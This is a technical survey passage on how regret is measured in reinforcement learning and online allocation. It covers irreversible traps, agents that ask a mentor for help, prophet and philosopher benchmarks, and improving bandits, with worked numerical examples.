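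Suppose the first step gives no reward and the horizon is 100, so the optimal policy earns 99. If the agent picks action 1 with probability q, its expected regret is 99(1 − q) when action 1 leads to Heaven and 99q when it leads to Hell. For any q, at least one of these is 49.5 or more. With horizon T, the worst-case regret is at least (T − 1)/2, which is linear in T. In a bandit, trying the weaker arm once loses at most one step's reward, but here the first choice fixes the reward at every later step, so the agent learns which action was better too late to use it.

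In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a "trap" if reaching it makes linear regret unavoidable. Algorithms designed for sublinear regret in very general environments usually explore at random occasionally, and Kosoy points out that they therefore enter every trap they encounter.

### The usual ways around the problem

Most research avoids this problem by assuming that the environment restarts after each episode, so a fatal mistake affects at most one episode. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its reach and a human supervisor who puts it back. This works in a laboratory, but nobody can return a patient to the state they were in before a mistake.

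Other work assumes that the agent can always recover by its own actions. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) contrasts environments where this holds with multichain ones, where the agent may be unable to leave some regions once it enters them, or to return to others once it leaves. For instance, a robot that drives down a steep slope may be unable to climb back up. CUCRL2, the conservative algorithm for the simulated warehouse, also relied on every policy eventually reaching every state.

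An agent can also avoid traps if it already knows which actions are dangerous, or if it can always decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw, 2025) studies an agent that chooses between running an existing policy, which could do unlimited damage, and abstaining, which earns 0. The agent's regret is sublinear if its situations are drawn independently from one distribution and similar situations bring similar rewards. This approach requires that abstaining is always harmless, which it wouldn't be for a car in the middle of a motorway.

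### Whose states count

A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent with the reference only in the states that the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then looks perfect, because the reference would also earn 0 there.

To see what this leaves out, let M be the reference's total reward when it runs from the start, and let A be the agent's total. Let C be the sum of the immediate rewards that the reference's actions would have earned in the states the agent visited. Then

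M − A = (M − C) + (C − A).

Plaut and colleagues call M − C the state-based regret and C − A the action-based regret. An agent that enters Hell has only state-based regret, so action-based regret does not measure its loss. Action-based regret can also be positive when the agent earns more than the mentor. The farmer in the earlier example can harvest for 1 and stay put, or plant for 0 and then earn 3 at every later step whatever he does. Over 100 steps, a farmer who plants first earns 197 more than a mentor who always harvests, but his action-based regret is 1 because he gives up the first harvest.

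| Agent and reference | M | C | A | Regret in the agent's states (C − A) | Regret from the start (M − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters Hell, reference enters Heaven | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Agent plants first, reference always harvests | 100 | 298 | 297 | 1 | −197 |

Running both policies from the start credits the reference with the effects of its own actions, as policy regret does in games.

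Some measures compare all future rewards from each state the agent reaches, not just immediate ones. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) does this with discounted rewards. Such a measure would credit planting, but it counts a fatal choice only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering Hell adds 9 to the regret at the first step and nothing afterwards, whether the horizon is 100 or a million. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) evaluates policies from the initial states, but it gives the learner an action that returns it there.

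*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even a standard that ignores past mistakes can be dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Such an agent can never permanently give up on an action, because it would then do badly in an environment that looks the same so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. If some course of action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 percent. The paper proves that, unless the true environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues regard as a serious incapacity.

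Their alternative, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. However, the guarantee again compares the two from Mentee's current situation. If Mentee's early mistakes have led it into a trap, the guarantee still holds because the mentor would do no better from there.

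Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add protection against early mistakes. Their agent plans for the worst case among the world-models it considers most probable. With enough pessimism, it will probably never cause an event of a given kind unless the mentor has caused one first. However, the agent's calculations are intractable in general.

### Asking questions

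Plaut and colleagues judge the agent from the start, with the mentor as the reference policy. The mentor may be suboptimal. At any step, the agent can ask what the mentor would do in the current state and then do it.

An agent that always asks the mentor has zero regret, so low regret alone is too easy to achieve. The number of questions is therefore a second measure, and the aim is for both to grow more slowly than T. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one question at the first step is enough to reach Heaven if the mentor knows the way. If the mentor would choose Hell, the agent can follow it there and still have zero regret, because regret is measured relative to the mentor.

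In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) earlier studied an agent whose only aim is to survive. They prove that if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than T, the agent can be almost certain to fail, even with a mentor who never fails. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. If a wrong action is fatal with an average probability of 1 in 40,000, its chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

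The 2025 paper therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. In one version, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, so a learner who sees the right answer after every step can keep its total mistakes to at most d, whatever states it faces. This rules out some very simple classes, such as "operate if the tumour is larger than x" for an unknown x, because an adversary can keep choosing sizes close to the threshold and cause endless mistakes. The other version allows such thresholds but requires the next state to be unpredictable enough that its probability isn't concentrated on a few carefully chosen cases.

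The agent must also be able to transfer what it learns between similar states. Each state s is a point in n-dimensional space. If the agent copies the action that the mentor π took in another state s′, the resulting probabilities of the next state must satisfy

‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

The left side is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any set of next states, and L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. A doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also suits a 3.1 mm spot in the same place. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone breaks this assumption, and the description has to change so that the two spots are further apart.

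### The algorithm and its three reductions

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the mentor's action from the answers it has received.
2. It looks for an earlier unfamiliar state in which it asked and the mentor took that action.
3. If there is no such state within a distance ε, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. With a small probability k/T it also asks the mentor, but only to improve later predictions.

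The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. Suppose T is 10,000, L is 1, and a learner who saw every answer would make at most five mistakes.

The first reduction deals with the missing answers. If the agent asks at random on about one step in ten, it may repeat each mistake about ten times before an answer corrects it. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 50, and the agent asks about 1,000 random questions. In general, asking k random questions multiplies the bound on mistakes by T/k.

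The second reduction limits the damage from each mistake. If any error can be fatal, the total danger must shrink as the horizon grows, not just the average error rate. The agent acts alone only if the mentor took the same action in a state within ε, so a mistake changes the chance of any outcome by at most Lε. With ε = 0.001, the 50 mistakes add at most 0.05 to the total chance of catastrophe. This requires more questions, because the agent must ask in every region it hasn't seen before. If states lie on a line of length 1 and there are two actions, the agent must ask on the order of 2,000 questions.

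The third reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards, using the same algorithm. A mistake can reduce the reward by up to 1 immediately. It also shifts the probabilities of later states by at most 0.001. Being in the wrong state could reduce the reward by up to 10,000 over the remaining steps, so this shift adds at most 10 to the regret. Each mistake therefore adds at most 11, and fifty mistakes add at most 550.

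For large T, the main term in the regret bound is the number of mistakes times LεT, which is of order LdεT²/k. The number of questions is of order k + 1/εⁿ. A smaller ε makes mistakes less harmful but leaves more unfamiliar regions to ask about. Plaut and colleagues choose ε and k so that both regret and the number of questions are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out logarithms and factors that do not depend on T. This is sublinear for every n, but only barely when n is large. The table ignores constants too.

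| Dimensions | Order of regret and questions | Questions in a million steps | Increase in T that halves the share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 316,000 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 | 4.2 million times |

A self-driving car's situation has far more than ten dimensions, so at this rate the human would be driving almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains a major open problem. Past demonstrations that cover the states the agent will meet could replace many of the questions. The paper establishes that an agent can become nearly independent of its mentor in an unknown environment with infinitely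 many states, without resets, even if some mistakes are permanent.

### Doing better than a safe mentor

This agent never sees rewards, so it can't tell when another action would be better than the mentor's. Kosoy's agent knows the reward of each state, so its reference can be the optimal policy. Its adviser must be safe but need not be skilled. The adviser must never take an action that reduces what the agent can earn in the long run, and must have at least a small probability ε of taking an optimal action in every state.

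An adviser who picks at random between two arms with means 0.5 and 0.6 meets these conditions, because neither arm does lasting harm. Always following this adviser for 10,000 steps earns an expected reward of 5,500, while the better arm earns 6,000. Delegating every decision therefore gives linear regret relative to the optimum but zero regret relative to the adviser.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It uses Thompson sampling, following the optimal policy for each hypothesis it draws. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the action is safe under all of them, since the adviser takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the adviser choose.

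Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ, which gives an effective horizon T of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Regret is of order T^(3/4), and the number of delegated decisions is of order T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegated decisions.

The regret bound has large constants, though: with ten hypotheses, five actions and an adviser who picks an optimal action 10 percent of the time, it exceeds the largest possible regret until T is above 34 million, even if its leading constant is 1. The numbers of states and actions must also be finite. Plaut and colleagues object that a real-world agent never sees exactly the same state twice, and that a finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption. Their own guarantee doesn't require a safe mentor, but it only ensures that the agent approaches that mentor's performance.

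### Comparing a policy with small changes to itself

If mistakes during training are harmless, a learner can improve on a poor reference policy by testing alternatives. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) studies tasks such as parsing a sentence, where a program makes T decisions in a row and each one affects the next. Learning to search means training a policy for such tasks, usually to imitate a reference policy. If the reference is a company's existing system for laying out web pages, matching it is pointless because the company can keep using that system.

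Their algorithm, LOLS, follows its current policy up to some decision, tries every action there and completes each attempt to see the final loss. It completes an attempt with the reference policy with probability β, and with its own policy otherwise. Let J(π) be the expected loss of policy π, ρ the reference policy, and J_t(π) the expected loss after the best available change to π's decision at step t alone. LOLS keeps

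β [J(π) − J(ρ)] + (1 − β) Σ_t [J(π) − J_t(π)]

below an error term that depends on how well it learns to predict losses. The second reference is thus the learner's own policy with one decision changed. Suppose the error term is zero and β is 0.5. If the learner only matches the reference, no change to a single decision can improve it. If its loss is 0.1 lower than the reference's, the possible improvements from single changes add up to at most 0.1.

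If the learner always follows the reference up to the decision it is testing, it never visits the states that its own mistakes lead to, so it doesn't learn to recover from those mistakes. In the parsing experiments, following its own policy up to that decision worked better in nearly every case. The table shows the percentage of words that these learners linked correctly.

| Quality of the reference | Completed by the reference | Completed by either, at random | Completed by the learner |
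|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Mixing the two cost almost nothing when the reference was optimal, and helped a great deal when it was bad.

But reaching a policy that no single change can improve may take an extremely long time. Suppose a policy is a list of T choices, each between two actions, so there are 2^T policies. Chang and colleagues prove that the losses can be arranged so that any algorithm that changes one choice at a time needs a number of updates proportional to 2^T, which is about a billion when T = 30. This holds even if the algorithm knows the exact loss of every policy one change away. The construction doesn't apply to some losses, such as the number of wrong labels.

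*On Local Regret* (Bowling and Zinkevich, 2012) uses a similar reference for repeated choices from a huge set. Twenty yes-or-no settings give about a million combinations, but each combination has only 20 neighbours that differ from it in one setting. The paper's general algorithm makes average regret relative to these neighbours as small as desired, but the horizon required can grow exponentially with the precision. The paper gives more practical bounds for cases where the settings can be learned separately.

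### Choosing among several advisers

A learner may also have several advisers and not know which is best. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) considers a learner given m policies, such as trading strategies written by different experts. Its algorithm, RLPA, chooses among the policies much as UCB chooses among arms. RLPA runs the chosen policy until that policy's total number of steps has doubled, or stops earlier if the rewards are clearly lower than its optimistic estimate allows.

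Regret relative to the best of the m policies is of order √(mT), ignoring logarithms, and doesn't depend on the number of states. As in the inventory problem, the reference value is T times a long-run average. The main assumption is that the best policy has the same long-run average reward from every starting state, and that a bad start reduces its total reward by only a limited amount. After trying a poor policy, RLPA can therefore switch to the best one and still get that long-run average. The Heaven or Hell problem violates this assumption because no policy earns any reward after entering Hell.

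In simulations on grids of up to 100 squares, RLPA's average regret hardly changed with the size of the grid, while the regret of a standard algorithm without advice rose significantly. One of RLPA's four policies was optimal, so the test didn't measure the loss from weak advice. If even the best of the policies is suboptimal, that loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with a suboptimal stock policy. Over a long enough horizon, a standard algorithm that learns the optimal policy would then overtake RLPA. Azar and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could benefit from good advice early on and still reach the optimum later.

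## Allocating a limited stock against a planner who knows the future

An airline with a fixed number of seats must accept or refuse each booking without knowing who will ask next. A common reference for such problems is a planner who sees every request before making the first decision. The planner's expected total reward is the offline optimum, which some papers call the hindsight optimum or the prophet benchmark. Nobody can follow this planner's policy, so even the best feasible policy usually has positive regret.

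### One unit and two offers

Suppose a seller has one unit. The first customer offers 0.5, and the second will offer 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The seller knows these probabilities but must answer the first customer before the second arrives. A feasible policy uses only what the seller has seen so far. The best feasible policy is to sell to the first customer, because that earns 0.5 and waiting earns 0.4 on average.

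The planner sells to the second customer if that customer will offer 1, and to the first otherwise. This earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so even the best feasible policy has a regret of 0.2.

If V* is the value of the best feasible policy, the regret of any policy π splits into two parts:

offline optimum − V(π) = (offline optimum − V*) + (V* − V(π)).

The first part is the loss from not knowing the future, and the second is avoidable error. A seller who waits has a regret of 0.3, of which 0.1 is avoidable. Oliveira, Singh and Singla (2026), in *Philosopher and Prophet Inequalities for Divisible Items*, call the planner the prophet and the best feasible policy the philosopher. They consider the philosopher often the better benchmark, because comparing an algorithm with it measures the loss from having to compute quickly and excludes the loss from not knowing the future.

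Avoidable error can be large if the seller ignores what earlier offers reveal. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three offers and two possible markets. In one version, each offer in an ordinary market is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. In a boom, which has probability 0.0001, each offer is a million with probability 0.01 and 100 otherwise. A first offer of 0 rules out a boom, so the seller should accept a second offer of 100. After a first offer of 100, it is better to wait in case there is a boom.

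| Policy | Value | Regret relative to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planner who knows the future | 5.95 | 0 |
| Best feasible policy | 4.96 | 0.99 |
| Best policy that ignores earlier offers | 3.99 | 1.96 |

### The competitive ratio

A policy's competitive ratio is its expected reward divided by the offline optimum, in the worst environment under consideration. In the example with two offers, selling at once earns 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent, of the offline optimum. With one unit to sell and independent offers from known distributions, a feasible policy can always earn at least half the offline optimum in expectation. *Fair Prophets* (2026) credits this result to Krengel and Sucheston (1977) and notes that no higher ratio holds in general. For example, if the first offer is certain to be 1 and the second is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, every feasible policy has an expected reward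 of at most 1, while the planner's is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

A seller using a fixed price can earn at least half the offline optimum in expectation. Let M be the highest offer, so the offline optimum is 𝔼[M], and suppose the seller accepts the first offer of at least τ = 𝔼[M]/2. If q is the probability that some offer reaches τ, the seller earns τ with probability q, plus any amount by which the accepted offer exceeds τ. Each customer finds the unit unsold with probability at least 1 − q, so this excess averages at least (1 − q)(𝔼[M] − τ) = (1 − q)τ. The expected total is therefore at least qτ + (1 − q)τ = τ. In the example with two offers, τ is 0.35 and the seller accepts the first offer.

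If all offers come from the same known distribution, the best guaranteed ratio rises to about 0.745. If the seller doesn't know the distribution, it falls to 1/e, or about 0.37. AmaniHamedani and colleagues study the cases in between, where the seller has a list of possible distributions and a probability for each. As the list grows, the best guaranteed ratio approaches 1/e, even though their algorithm can get arbitrarily close to V*. A policy that earns only 40 percent of the offline optimum may therefore be close to the best possible.

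### Many units

If a shop has B units and each customer wants one, the planner simply serves the B highest offers. When requests use several resources, the planner can solve a linear program, as in *Resource-Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent for Online Linear Programming without Re-solving* (2026). It chooses a fraction z_t between 0 and 1 of each request to serve, so as to maximise

r₁z₁ + r₂z₂ + … + r_Tz_T,

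where r_t is the reward for request t and the total use of each resource must stay within the stock. The planner could always copy the policy's own decisions, so realised regret is never negative, even in a lucky run.

With more units, knowing the future can give the planner no advantage. Suppose a shop has 50 units for 100 customers, each of whom offers either 1 or 0.5. The shop can refuse the first 50 low offers and accept everything else while stock lasts. If 40 customers make high offers, it sells to all of them and to 10 of the others, as the planner would. If 60 customers make high offers, it refuses all 40 low offers and sells every unit for 1. Its regret is zero for every sequence of offers.

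With more kinds of request, some mistakes are unavoidable. Even so, Chen reports in *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) that earlier researchers found policies whose regret relative to the offline optimum stays below a constant as the stock and the horizon grow together. But when requests vary randomly in both size and reward, as in *Online Resource Allocation with Continuous Random Consumption* (2026), there are cases where every feasible policy's regret grows as a power of T.

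The planner can also be too strong a reference if decisions affect a random state. Chen's example is a company that sends computing tasks to several clusters, which slow down when heavily loaded. A planner who foresees every random change in load can gain from that knowledge at each step, and Chen reports that the planner's lead over the best feasible policy can grow in proportion to T. Chen therefore uses a linear program that replaces random requests and transitions with their averages. No feasible policy can earn more than this program's value, and under certain conditions the best policy's earnings are within a constant of that value.

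### An upper bound on an unknown optimum

The offline optimum can be easy to compute even when V* is not. Oliveira and colleagues prove that finding the best feasible policy is #P-hard even for a single divisible resource, such as bandwidth. (#P contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula.) An analyst can still find a range for V* by simulation:

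1. Generate many sequences of requests.
2. Run a feasible policy on each one and average its rewards. This estimates a lower bound on V*.
3. Solve each sequence with full knowledge of it and average the results. This estimates an upper bound.

If the policy earns 96 and the planner 100, no feasible policy can be more than 4 better. If the policy earns 60, the analyst can't tell how much of the gap is avoidable. Balseiro and Brown point out in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* (2019) that perfect information is quite valuable in many problems, which makes the planner's earnings a loose upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn.

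Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, tighten the bound by charging the planner for using foresight. In the example with two offers, the analyst could charge the planner 0.6 for keeping the unit when the second offer will be 1, and pay it 0.4 for keeping the unit when that offer will be 0. A seller who keeps the unit without foreseeing the offer pays 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0 on average, so the charges don't change the value of any feasible policy. The planner now gets 0.4 from keeping the unit in either case, so it sells at once for 0.5. This lowers the upper bound from 0.7 to 0.5, which equals V*.

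The analyst can set these charges perfectly only by knowing the value of continuing under the best feasible policy, which is usually unknown. Rough estimates still help. For example, charges and payments half as large would reduce the bound to 0.58.

A forecast of the planner's reward can also help to improve a policy. AmaniHamedani and colleagues update this forecast after every offer. With some probability, their algorithm follows an existing policy. Otherwise, it accepts the first offer that is at least a randomly chosen fraction of the current forecast. This second rule does well if some offer comes close to the forecast. If none does, no feasible policy could have earned close to the forecast, so the existing policy earns a larger fraction of V* than of the planner's reward. One round turns a guarantee of 1/e of the offline optimum into one of half of V*. Further rounds use lower forecasts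 and get closer to V*.

### References that see a few steps ahead

A planner with limited foresight is often a less extreme reference than one who knows the whole future. In *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, Polatov and Sabag (2026) study systems that respond to an outside disturbance at each step, such as a shop's daily demand. The policy acts before it sees the current disturbance, while the reference first sees k disturbances, starting with the current one. With k = 1 the reference knows today's demand, and with k = 2 it also knows tomorrow's. Polatov and Sabag assign no probabilities to the disturbances and look for the policy whose largest regret over all possible sequences is smallest.

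The reference's current action depends on disturbances that haven't been observed yet, but its action k steps ago can be computed from those that have. The dynamic program therefore tracks the policy's current state, the reference's state k steps ago and the last k disturbances. At each step, it adds the reference's reward from k steps ago and subtracts the policy's current reward. It works backwards from the horizon, choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret over the remaining steps.

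This delay leaves some rewards unpaired. If T is 10 and k is 2, the policy's third reward is paired with the reference's first, and its tenth with the reference's eighth. The program subtracts the policy's first two rewards separately and adds the reference's last two at the end in a term called the tail value. Suppose the reference earns 1 per step and the policy 0.5. The differences in the eight pairs add up to 4, the policy's first two rewards subtract 1, and the tail value adds 2, which gives the correct regret of 5. Without the tail value, the result would be 3, as if the reference had stopped earning two steps early.

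The program grows quickly with k. For a shop with 40 stock levels and 24 demand levels, it has 38,400 combinations when k = 1 and about 22 million when k = 3.

Polatov and Sabag tested their method on such a shop, with average demand switching between a low and a high rate. The table gives total rewards, which are negative because the shop has only costs. (These tests used discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.)

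| Policy | Demand of 4 or 7 | Demand of 8 or 11 | Demand of 16 or 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for an average demand of 5 | −19.0 | −45.2 | −113.0 |
| Best worst-case reward | −57.5 | −51.4 | −72.2 |
| Least regret, k = 1 | −44.3 | −41.9 | −78.9 |
| Least regret, k = 2 | −39.9 | −38.5 | −82.0 |

The policies with the least regret performed best when demand was intermediate, and between the other two when demand was low or high. Giving the reference policy more foresight helped at low and intermediate demand but not at high demand.

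*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (2026) notes, however, that seeing transitions even one step ahead can multiply the attainable reward by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. A policy without lookahead may therefore still earn far less than a reference with k = 1.

### Knowing averages but not outcomes

Investment returns are so noisy that any fund manager would do far worse than a planner who knew them in advance. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) uses a reference planner who knows the expected returns in each period but not the actual ones.

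Suppose asset A returns 5 or −3 percent each month with equal probability, and asset B independently returns 4.5 or −3.5 percent. Their averages are 1 and 0.5 percent, so Aldridge's reference always holds A. A planner who knew the actual returns would pick the better asset each month and earn 2.875 percent on average. If a manager averages 0.8 percent a month, the regret over a year, without compounding, is 2.4 percentage points relative to Aldridge's reference and 24.9 relative to the planner. The 22.5-point difference comes from the planner knowing returns that nobody could have predicted.

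Aldridge wants auditors to be able to estimate regret without seeing inside an algorithm. If c is the cost of holding an asset (the negative of its return) and z the amount held, then

𝔼[cz] = 𝔼[c]𝔼[z] + Cov(c, z).

With several assets, the same formula applies to their sum. If the algorithm's average holdings equal the reference's, the first term is the reference's expected cost, so the regret is the covariance between costs and holdings. An auditor can estimate this covariance from past records.

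The condition on average holdings matters. A manager who always holds B has zero covariance because the holdings never change, but earns 0.5 percentage points less per month than the reference. Aldridge gives a correction for such cases, but it depends on the expected returns, which an auditor may not know.

### Requests that react to the policy

So far, the planner has received the same requests as the policy. If customers react to what the seller does, each policy faces its own sequence of requests and therefore has its own offline optimum. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with one unit and two customers. The first customer offers 0.1. The second offers 1 if the seller has already sold the unit, and 0 otherwise.

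| Policy | Reward | Offers received | Planner's reward for those offers | Regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | 0.1 | 0.1, then 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.1, then 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Waiting earns nothing but has the lower regret. No policy can earn the planner's reward of 1, because that requires keeping the unit for a customer who offers 1 only if the unit is already gone.

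The ratio ranks the two policies correctly, but it is misleadingly low. Selling at once is the best any seller can do here, yet its ratio is only 0.1. If the first offer is ε instead of 0.1, no policy, even a randomised one, has a ratio above ε. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that for any positive number, there is a two-period problem in which every policy's ratio is below that number.

One remedy is to let the customers react to the reference policy too, as policy regret does in repeated games. If each policy runs from the start with the same reacting customers, selling at once has zero regret and waiting has a regret of 0.1. But learning from experience may still be impossible. Wang and colleagues show that, over H periods with rewards between 0 and 1, one bad early decision can reduce the total later reward by as much as H − 1, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

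The method aims to maximise the revenue a firm can guarantee, whichever of the permitted reactions occurs. In small test problems, it achieved 99.9 percent of the highest possible guarantee, while two standard allocation rules achieved 93.5 and 75 percent.

### When every policy has linear regret

In some problems, regret grows in proportion to T for every policy, so the competitive ratio can separate good policies from bad ones when the growth rate of regret can't. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, studies bandits whose arms improve with use. Each arm might be a technology that becomes more productive as a company invests in it. An arm's reward depends on how many times the player has pulled it, and each pull raises the reward by no more than the previous pull did.

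Suppose there are two arms and 100 steps. Both arms pay 0.01 on the first pull, 0.02 on the second and so on, but one of them stops improving at 0.5. Always pulling the arm that keeps improving earns 50.5. The player can't tell the arms apart until they have pulled one 51 times. Staying with the arm that stopped improving earns 37.75, while switching after 50 pulls earns 25.5. The best policy is therefore to pick an arm at random and keep it, which earns 44.1 on average.

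That is a regret of about 6.4. If the horizon is 1,000 and the weaker arm stops improving after 500 pulls, the regret is about 63, so it grows linearly. Yet the policy still earns about 87 percent of the optimum at both horizons. (If the weaker arm always stopped after 50 pulls, the player would have plenty of time to switch at long horizons. Ravichandran notes that earlier work achieved sublinear regret by fixing the arms before letting T grow.)

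With many arms, the ratio can be much lower. Suppose there are 100 arms and 10,000 steps. One arm improves steadily until it pays 1, and the others stop improving at 0.1 after 1,000 pulls. The player can test at most ten arms for that long, so the chance of finding the good one is at most 10 percent. A player who doesn't find it earns at most 1,000, while the good arm yields about 5,000. The expected reward is therefore at most about 1,500, or 30 percent of the optimum. With k arms, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 3/√k.

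A simple randomised algorithm matches this rate if it is given a rough estimate of m, the best arm's final reward. The algorithm picks an arm at random and keeps pulling it as long as the nth pull gives a reward of at least mn/T, which is the reward of an arm that improves steadily to m. If the reward falls below this line, the algorithm switches to another random arm. The best arm never falls below the line because its improvements don't increase over time. If the algorithm has to estimate m first, its guarantee falls by a further factor of order log k.

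The proved guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For 100 arms, it is about 1/80 of the optimum, even if the algorithm knows m. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) shows that better guarantees are possible when arms improve quickly at first. Suppose that after any fraction x of the horizon, every arm has reached at least √x times its final reward, so it is at least halfway there after a quarter of the horizon. With k arms, the guaranteed fraction of the optimum then improves from order 1/√k to order 1/k^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. For 100 arms, this is a change from 0.1 to about 0.22, before constant and logarithmic factors.
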